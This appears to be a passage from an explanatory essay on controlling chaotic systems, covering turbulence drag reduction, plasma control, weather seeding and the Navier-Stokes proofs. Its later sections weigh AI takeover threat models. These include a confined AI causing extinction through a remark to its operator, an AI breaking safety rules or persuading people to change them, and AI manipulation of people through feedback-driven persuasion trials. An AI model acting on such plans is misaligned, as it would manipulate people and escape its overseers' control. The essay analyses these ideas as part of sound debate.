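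If the pattern holds, feedback should work when sensors and actuators cover the whole wall and lose most of its benefit when there are only a few. Strong open-loop forcing of the whole wall should work without sensors.

In 1994 Haecheon Choi, Parviz Moin and John Kim simulated a feedback method called opposition control. The controller measures the flow towards or away from the wall on a plane just above the surface, then blows or sucks fluid through the wall at the opposite velocity:

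v_wall = −v_plane

This weakened the eddies' effect on the wall and reduced drag by up to about 25%, according to Zhou and colleagues. The simulated controller could measure and act almost everywhere, so it could oppose many eddies at once.

Zhou and colleagues compared opposition control with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They ran simulations at three friction Reynolds numbers, which measure roughly how much larger the biggest eddies are than the smallest.

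| Friction Reynolds number | Drag reduction, opposition control | Drag reduction, best learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| About 180 | 24.0% | 35.6% |
| About 550 | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| About 1,000 | 18.5% | 27.7% |

Much of the learned controllers' advantage depended on the maximum blowing speed allowed. With the tightest limit, learned control reduced drag by 24.9% at the lowest Reynolds number and 20.8% at the middle one, about the same as opposition control. The best results came with a limit three times as high. Both methods also became less effective as the Reynolds number rose, and aircraft operate at much higher Reynolds numbers.

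A local rule may be enough to deal with many eddies if there are sensors and actuators everywhere to apply it. *Improving turbulence control through explainable deep learning* (2025) describes controllers that were trained in a small simulated channel with a single self-sustaining cycle of eddies, then tested in a larger channel where many such cycles interact.

### From simulation to the wind tunnel

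A real controller cannot easily measure the flow above the wall. *Linear instability and resonance effects in large-scale opposition flow control* (2021) lists this as one of the two main practical difficulties, along with how fast the actuators must be.

Cavallazzi, Pérez Cuadrado and Pinelli (2026), in *Offline accuracy is not enough*, used simulations to try to solve the measurement problem by training a neural network to infer the flow above the wall from friction at the wall. On recorded data, its estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the true flow. When the estimates controlled the blowing, the correlation fell below 0.5 after about five control cycles and reached zero after fifteen to twenty. Small errors in the blowing changed the flow until it no longer resembled the training data, which made the next estimates worse.

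The researchers filtered out the fine detail that the network could not estimate reliably and retrained it twice on the flow produced under its own control. The final controller sustained a 19.7% drag reduction, compared with 22.7% for opposition control with perfect measurements. A good model of the uncontrolled system, or of the system under a different controller, is therefore not enough. But retraining required data on the true flow above the wall, which were available in the simulation but would not be available from a real wall sensor.

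Modern electronics can reach the required speed. In a wind tunnel at Delft University of Technology, with air moving at 15 metres per second, the same control cycle would last about 65 microseconds, which is about 15,000 corrections a second and similar to the rates on tokamaks. However, copying the simulation's grid at that scale would require about 60 million measurement and blowing points per square metre. A coarser grid might work, but Dacome (2025), in *Real-time control of wall-bounded turbulence*, still estimates that an aircraft fuselage could need hundreds or thousands of control stations along its length.

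Experimenters have therefore aimed at larger, slower eddies further from the wall. In *Opposition flow control for reducing skin-friction drag of a turbulent boundary layer*, Dacome, Mörsch and colleagues (2023) used one sensor and one air jet in the Delft tunnel. Firing the jet into fast-moving regions reduced the energy of the large eddies by about 40%, while firing it into slow-moving regions increased it by about 45%, so the timing clearly affected the eddies.

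The jet's timing mattered much less for drag. Friction was about 10% lower than without control, but only about 3% lower than when the same jet fired out of step with the eddies, so most of the reduction came from the jet's average effect. Dacome and colleagues credit an earlier experiment by Abbassi and colleagues with a reduction of about 3%, but *Coupled dynamics of wall pressure and transpiration* (2024) lists that experiment among attempts with no statistically significant effect.

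Open-loop forcing has produced larger drag reductions in the laboratory. In *Spatially developing drag reduction across a finite oscillating wall*, Galli, Scaiola and colleagues (2026) moved a 40-centimetre-long section of wall from side to side 19 times a second, without sensing the eddies, and measured a 32% drag reduction. They report that earlier experiments reached at most 25% and that simulations have reached more than 40%.

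The motor used about 120 watts. Based on the wall friction and air speed, drag on the plate consumed roughly 0.03 watts, so the reduction saved about 0.01 watts. Much of the motor's power probably went into moving the plate and its mechanism, and a better drive would need less. But Marusic, Chandran and colleagues (2021) also found, in *An energy-efficient pathway to turbulent drag reduction*, that fast oscillation reduced drag by up to 25% but used more power than it saved. Slower oscillation aimed at larger eddies reduced drag by up to 13% and used much less power, according to the University of Melbourne's *An energy-efficient method to reduce drag in high-turbulence conditions*.

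The results broadly match the predictions, but success also depends on whether the benefit justifies the energy used to steer the system. A defibrillator is worth its energy because it saves a life, while drag reduction is worthwhile only if it saves more energy than it uses. This favours passive methods. Dacome reports that some airlines have fitted aircraft with riblets, fine grooves that reduce friction without sensors or power, while active control of skin friction is not yet widely used.

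### Where the evidence is too thin

The drag experiments are an imperfect test of the pattern, because the simulations and the wind-tunnel feedback experiments differ in Reynolds number, in the eddies they target, and in how many sensors and actuators they use. The results were also known before anyone applied the pattern to them.

The seven cases cannot separate the explanations statistically either, because strong actuators, good measurements and repeatable trials usually occur together. All three are easier to arrange in a small device than in the sky. Calling control authority high whenever control succeeds also risks circular reasoning. Comparing the energy or force of the push with that of the system in advance reduces this risk, but the energy comparison can mislead when a small push triggers a large release of energy, as in a supercooled cloud.

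Tearing avoidance does not fit clearly into either group of successes. Its actuators are moderately strong, its forecasts are useful but imperfect, and seven discharges are too few to tell how reliable it is. No one has tested repeated, measured corrections on a real storm. Cloud and hurricane seeding failed using weak open-loop pushes, so those failures don't show how well feedback would work with a stronger actuator.

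Wind tunnel experiments could help separate some of these explanations. They could vary the number of sensors and jets while keeping the total blowing constant, then vary the blowing with the layout fixed. Firing the same jets out of step, as Dacome and colleagues did, would show how much of any improvement came from feedback.

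## What the record implies for an advanced AI

Most of the failures to steer real weather happened because the pushes were weak, but the people who chose them also had crude models and little data. A much more capable AI might do better. How much better depends on which obstacles intelligence can remove, and writers on AI disagree about this.

### The argument for a low ceiling

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits how skilled any intelligence can be at some tasks. They wrote the essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. By "superintelligence" they mean a system with arbitrarily high cognitive ability or unlimited computing power and memory, bound only by the laws of physics. They are responding to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force and position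 in nature and could therefore foresee everything.

An AI may have little room to outdo people at a task, either because people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or because it is too hard for anything to do well. Heninger and Johnson put long-range prediction of chaotic motion in the second group. Every measurement has some error, quantum uncertainty prevents a perfect one, and better measurement extends the forecast only logarithmically. They accept that a superintelligence might predict the statistics of chaotic motion better than people do, and that many other tasks leave ample room for improvement.

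AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the argument to stories in which a confined AI causes human extinction through a remark to its operator. The remark slightly changes the operator's tone of voice in the next conversation, which starts a chain of events that ends in extinction. AI Impacts considers such a plan impossible for any intelligence, because the outcome would depend on something chaotic somewhere along the chain. But it also doubts that people aided by specialised AI could match a superintelligence, since people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

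Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a similar view of prediction in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expects even incredibly powerful AI to predict "only marginally further ahead" in a chaotic system, in the general case, than today's people and computers. He lists other limits, including a lack of data, the speed of the outside world and the laws of physics, but expects intelligence to find ways around many of them over time, for instance by building better instruments.

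### The pinball calculation

Heninger (2023) illustrates the argument with an idealised pinball table. Three disks of radius R form a triangle, with a gap L between each pair. The ball moves without friction, and the player tries to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Consider two possible paths of the ball, side by side and a small distance d apart:

1. The paths meet the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces in directions that differ by at least d/R.
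2. The bounce doubles this difference, so the paths leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other.
3. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least (2L/R)·d apart.

With R = 2 centimetres and L = 5 centimetres, the error grows at least fivefold per bounce. If it starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, then after 12 bounces it is

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m ≈ 0.024 m

This is 2.4 centimetres, more than a disk's radius, so one path could hit the centre of a disk that the other misses. A player who launches the ball with an error of 0.1 millimetres loses track of it after about four bounces. Making the launch a million times more precise would let the player track the ball for fewer than nine more bounces.

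Heninger also concludes that a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. Critics mostly accept the arithmetic but reject this broader conclusion.

### The replies

One reply, which Heninger makes himself, is that skilled players keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. He thinks this supports his argument, because players improve by avoiding chaos. Critics answer that the calculation limits how many bounces can be predicted but not the score. The critics' argument is stronger, because an AI's power depends on what it can achieve, which corresponds to the score.

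An agent can choose plans that do not depend on unpredictable events. The AI Impacts argument is consistent with this, since it applies only where predicting chaotic motion matters. The two sides then disagree about how many important goals require such predictions, and neither has measured that.

Critics also object that if chaos is common and planning requires prediction, people should fail at most things too, yet they succeed at many. AI Impacts replies that, in predicting human behaviour, some of the relevant brain activity may not be chaotic, some chaos has stable statistics, and people can use their own brains as models of other people's. The objection is a good one against the claim that chaos limits intelligence in general, but Heninger and Johnson make a narrower claim about particular skills. People do fail at some of these, such as forecasting the weather on a given day next month.

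Another reply is that sensitivity makes a system easier to steer, because small pushes have large effects. On this view, fast correction, good prediction and strong pushes can substitute for one another.

### How the claims fit the cases

The magnetoelastic ribbon is a counterexample to Heninger's broader conclusion. Its operators held it on an orbit for 64 hours, although deviations doubled every second or two. The limit of 12 bounces for his pinball applies to a ball that nobody touches after the launch. Even the pinball would be controllable if the player could nudge it between bounces. If a sensor located the ball to within 0.1 millimetres after each bounce, the error would typically grow to somewhat more than half a millimetre by the next one, and a nudge of that size would correct it. By the data-rate theorem, the controller would need at least 2.3 bits per bounce.

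The three-body problem, Amodei's example of a chaotic system, also shows how prediction and control differ. It describes the motion of the ISEE-3 spacecraft, which controllers kept in an unstable orbit for four years with fifteen small corrections.

None of the successful cases relied on a tiny push followed by a long, uncorrected chain of consequences, which supports AI Impacts' skepticism about plans that work this way.

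AI Impacts and its critics are both too optimistic about controlling the weather. AI Impacts describes weather as already partly controllable, citing cloud seeding, and adds that operators would have to adjust their inputs daily to keep up with growing errors. But cloud seeders do not make such corrections, and their effect over a season remains uncertain. Critics who suggest steering hurricanes rely on a method that has worked only in simulations.

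Fast correction, good prediction and strong pushes can only partly substitute for one another. Accurate tracking let ISEE-3's controllers use small burns, but faster measurements would not let the DIII-D tokamak's heating beams cancel individual eddies, because the beams respond too slowly.

### What better reasoning can and cannot supply

An advanced AI could improve every part of a control system, but each part also needs something that reasoning alone cannot provide.

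| Part of the task | What better reasoning could add | What must come from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the present state | More information from the same sensors, and better places to put new ones | Measurements of every direction that needs correcting |
| Predicting the response to a push | Faster and more accurate models | Data on how the real system responds |
| Pushing | Better timing, better targets and new kinds of actuator | Energy, materials and time to build |
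| Getting access | Plans that need less of it | Permission and physical reach |
| Checking the result | Trials that need fewer cases | Treated and untreated cases |

Better timing can reduce the push needed, but only if measurements improve as well. In the simulation of Hurricane Sandy, the gap between the pushed and unpushed storms doubled about every 15 hours for two days. If an AI found a way to make a push grow at that rate for ten days, the push would grow about 65,000-fold, so moving the storm 5 metres at the start would move it roughly 300 kilometres by the end. But an error of 5 metres in the storm's measured starting position would grow just as much. A hurricane's eye is kilometres across, and its centre isn't defined to within 5 metres. Repeated corrections would allow larger measurement errors, but the operator would have to reach the storm each time.

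Choosing a better target may help more than controlling a system more precisely. Operators at DIII-D, for example, tried to avoid tearing modes instead of correcting them. A government that wants fewer hurricane deaths can move people out of the storm's path without changing the storm.

New actuators could make the largest difference. In the heart, field pulses worked much better than a single electrode, and an AI might find a comparable improvement for storms. An actuator need not supply all the energy. The surface film suggested for weakening cyclones might take far less energy than removing water vapour directly, but someone would still have to make enough of it and spread it over the sea. Even an advanced AI could not have made Project Stormfury's method work in hurricanes with almost no supercooled water.

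Trials also take time. To detect a 5% increase in snowfall from cloud seeding in one winter with 25 suitable storms, evaluators would have to reduce the scatter of single comparisons from 50% to about 9%. A much better forecast of natural snowfall might do that, but they would still have to wait for the winter and measure the snow.

These limits apply to an AI that can only think. Amodei imagines one that also designs experiments and runs them through robots or human assistants. With money and permission, it could collect its own measurements and build its own equipment. It would still have to follow safety rules like the one that left Stormfury with few eligible hurricanes, unless it could persuade people to change them or was willing to break them.

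### What learning systems have contributed so far

Plasma control offers the best evidence of what learning adds. Adishchev and colleagues cite work on learned control or planning for at least six tokamaks: TCV, DIII-D, EAST, HL-3, EXL-50U and KSTAR. The main gains so far are faster controller design and earlier warnings of instability, but conventional controllers remain competitive in accuracy.

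*AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) describes PACMAN, a software framework from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and Princeton University in which AI makes split-second decisions while people still set the goals. Its developers tested it successfully in five experiments on a real fusion machine.

All these systems depend on data from real machines or on simulators that engineers built from experience with them, and developers plan to keep collecting data. Antipov (2026), in *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд*, reports that NVIDIA and DeepMind are working on a digital twin of the SPARC tokamak, a matching simulation that will learn from every pulse.

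Most of the controllers are small networks trained for one task, so their results do not show the most that an advanced AI could achieve. But the network that controlled TCV had to finish each calculation within 50 microseconds, so a much larger AI would probably contribute more by designing the controller, the sensors and the experiments than by running the machine in real time.

Learning systems have designed weather interventions only for simulations and forecasts. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses a generative model, a type of AI that produces realistic examples, to search for changes that would alter forecast rain or snow. It also cites research on adversarial attacks, which make small changes to a forecasting model's input to produce a wrong forecast. The two searches are worryingly similar, because an optimiser set to change the forecast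 may find an intervention that would change the real weather or a flaw in the forecasting model, and a stronger optimiser would be better at finding both.

One safeguard is to test the same push in a different kind of model. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) does this for typhoons, comparing fast-growing disturbances with random ones in both FuXi, a learned weather model, and WRF, a conventional physics-based model. A push that works in both is less likely to depend on a flaw in one, although only a real experiment could show that it works in the atmosphere.

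### The Navier-Stokes proofs

In 2026 AI solved a famous mathematical problem about fluids. The Navier-Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid that cannot be compressed:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force per unit of mass. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in finite time, which they call blowup. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that it can under a smooth outside force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the result and the controversy around it on 8 September. In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI heavily to prove blowup with no outside force and produced a computer-checkable version of the proof. The mathematician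 Terence Tao (2026) describes their work in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

In OpenAI's construction, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force creates a vortex, whose core narrows and spins faster as blowup approaches. For every hundredfold drop in the time remaining, the core's radius shrinks tenfold and its highest speeds rise slightly more than tenfold. The core shrinks so quickly that its total energy falls even as its speed grows without limit.

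Keeping such a vortex going would normally take an outside force that also grows without limit. The proof avoids this by adding ripples around the core that carry momentum to where it sustains the vortex. An exponentially small force starts each ripple, and differences in speed within the flow then amplify the ripple. Tao (2026) explained in a post on 8 September that Alpöge and Buckmaster's earlier proofs for other fluid equations also use the large-scale flow to amplify small waves exponentially.

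This resembles the hope of steering weather with small pushes, but the mathematicians had advantages no operator has. OpenAI chose the flow it wanted, then calculated the force the equations require. As a method of control, this is open-loop and depends on perfect knowledge and a perfect actuator. The fluid starts perfectly still, contains no stray disturbances and receives exactly the right force at ever smaller scales. In a real fluid, the flow could amplify stray ripples as well as the intended ones. The construction would also eventually need detail smaller than a molecule, where the equations no longer describe the fluid.

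The practical consequences are therefore modest so far. On 3 September, before OpenAI announced its proof, Tao (2026) expected that neither answer would radically change weather modelling. John D. Cook points out in *Navier-Stokes in the news* that engineers have solved the equations numerically for decades. In *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, Adam Kovac asked fluid specialists what would change. The engineer Justin Beroz replied "not much", and Florian Schaefer of New York University explained that the equations were always an approximation.

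The methods behind the proofs might still lead to better simulations. Beroz told Kovac that developing a new aeroplane can cost $30 billion and take a decade, and that about half of the time and money goes on physical prototypes and wind-tunnel tests because the software is poor. Better simulations would also help engineers design actuators and train controllers.

However, controlling a particular flow requires observing it as well as knowing its equations. In the simulated channel studied by Cavallazzi and colleagues, the flow followed known equations exactly, yet the first controller lost track of it when it could measure only friction at the wall. By contrast, AI has advanced quickly in mathematics partly because a computer can check a proof without observing anything in the world.

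### Brains, markets and societies

AI Impacts extends its argument to people, inferring that they may be harder to manipulate than some writers fear because an AI could not rehearse its messages on an exact simulation of its target. It estimates that, where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching the original within about a second. This is an analogy, because nobody has shown that the behaviour an AI might try to influence depends on chaos. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically or regularly, depending on the conditions. In recordings of the whole brain's electrical activity, researchers can seldom distinguish chaos from noise.

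The physical cases give reason to doubt that inference. A persuader who wants a particular decision, such as a purchase or a vote, does not need to control every thought that leads to it. Many trains of thought may end in the same decision, just as many wave patterns in the heart can end in the same quiet state. A conversation also provides feedback, because the persuader hears each answer before choosing the next words. But people, unlike storms, can notice manipulation and resist it, ask others for advice and hear opposing arguments.

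Markets also change when people try to exploit them. AI Impacts thinks they probably contain some chaos, but prefers to call them "anti-inductive", because traders look for patterns and react to the ones they find. Amodei suspects that an economy is a bit like a chaotic system, too complex to manage mainly from the centre. He also reports the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's counterargument that companies such as Walmart and Uber are beginning to know enough to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could.

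To test the analogy, researchers would need to choose a specific variable, such as a price or an opinion, and measure how quickly small differences in it grow. They would also need to measure how far the available messages or trades can move it compared with everything else that affects it. For persuasion, they could randomly assign volunteers to talk with AI systems of increasing capability and check weeks later whether the groups' opinions still differed. If the effect levelled off as capability rose, that would be evidence of a low limit on AI persuasion. AI Impacts suggested examining the most effective brainwashing people have achieved, but had not done so when it published the argument.

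Such trials are much easier to repeat than hurricane experiments. If about half of the volunteers normally hold an opinion, detecting a difference of 2 percentage points between two AI systems takes roughly 10,000 people per group, calculated the same way as for cloud seeding. A large online service could reach that many people in a day. An AI learning to persuade people could run the same kind of trial, so the shortage of repeat cases that limits weather control may do little to protect people from AI persuasion.
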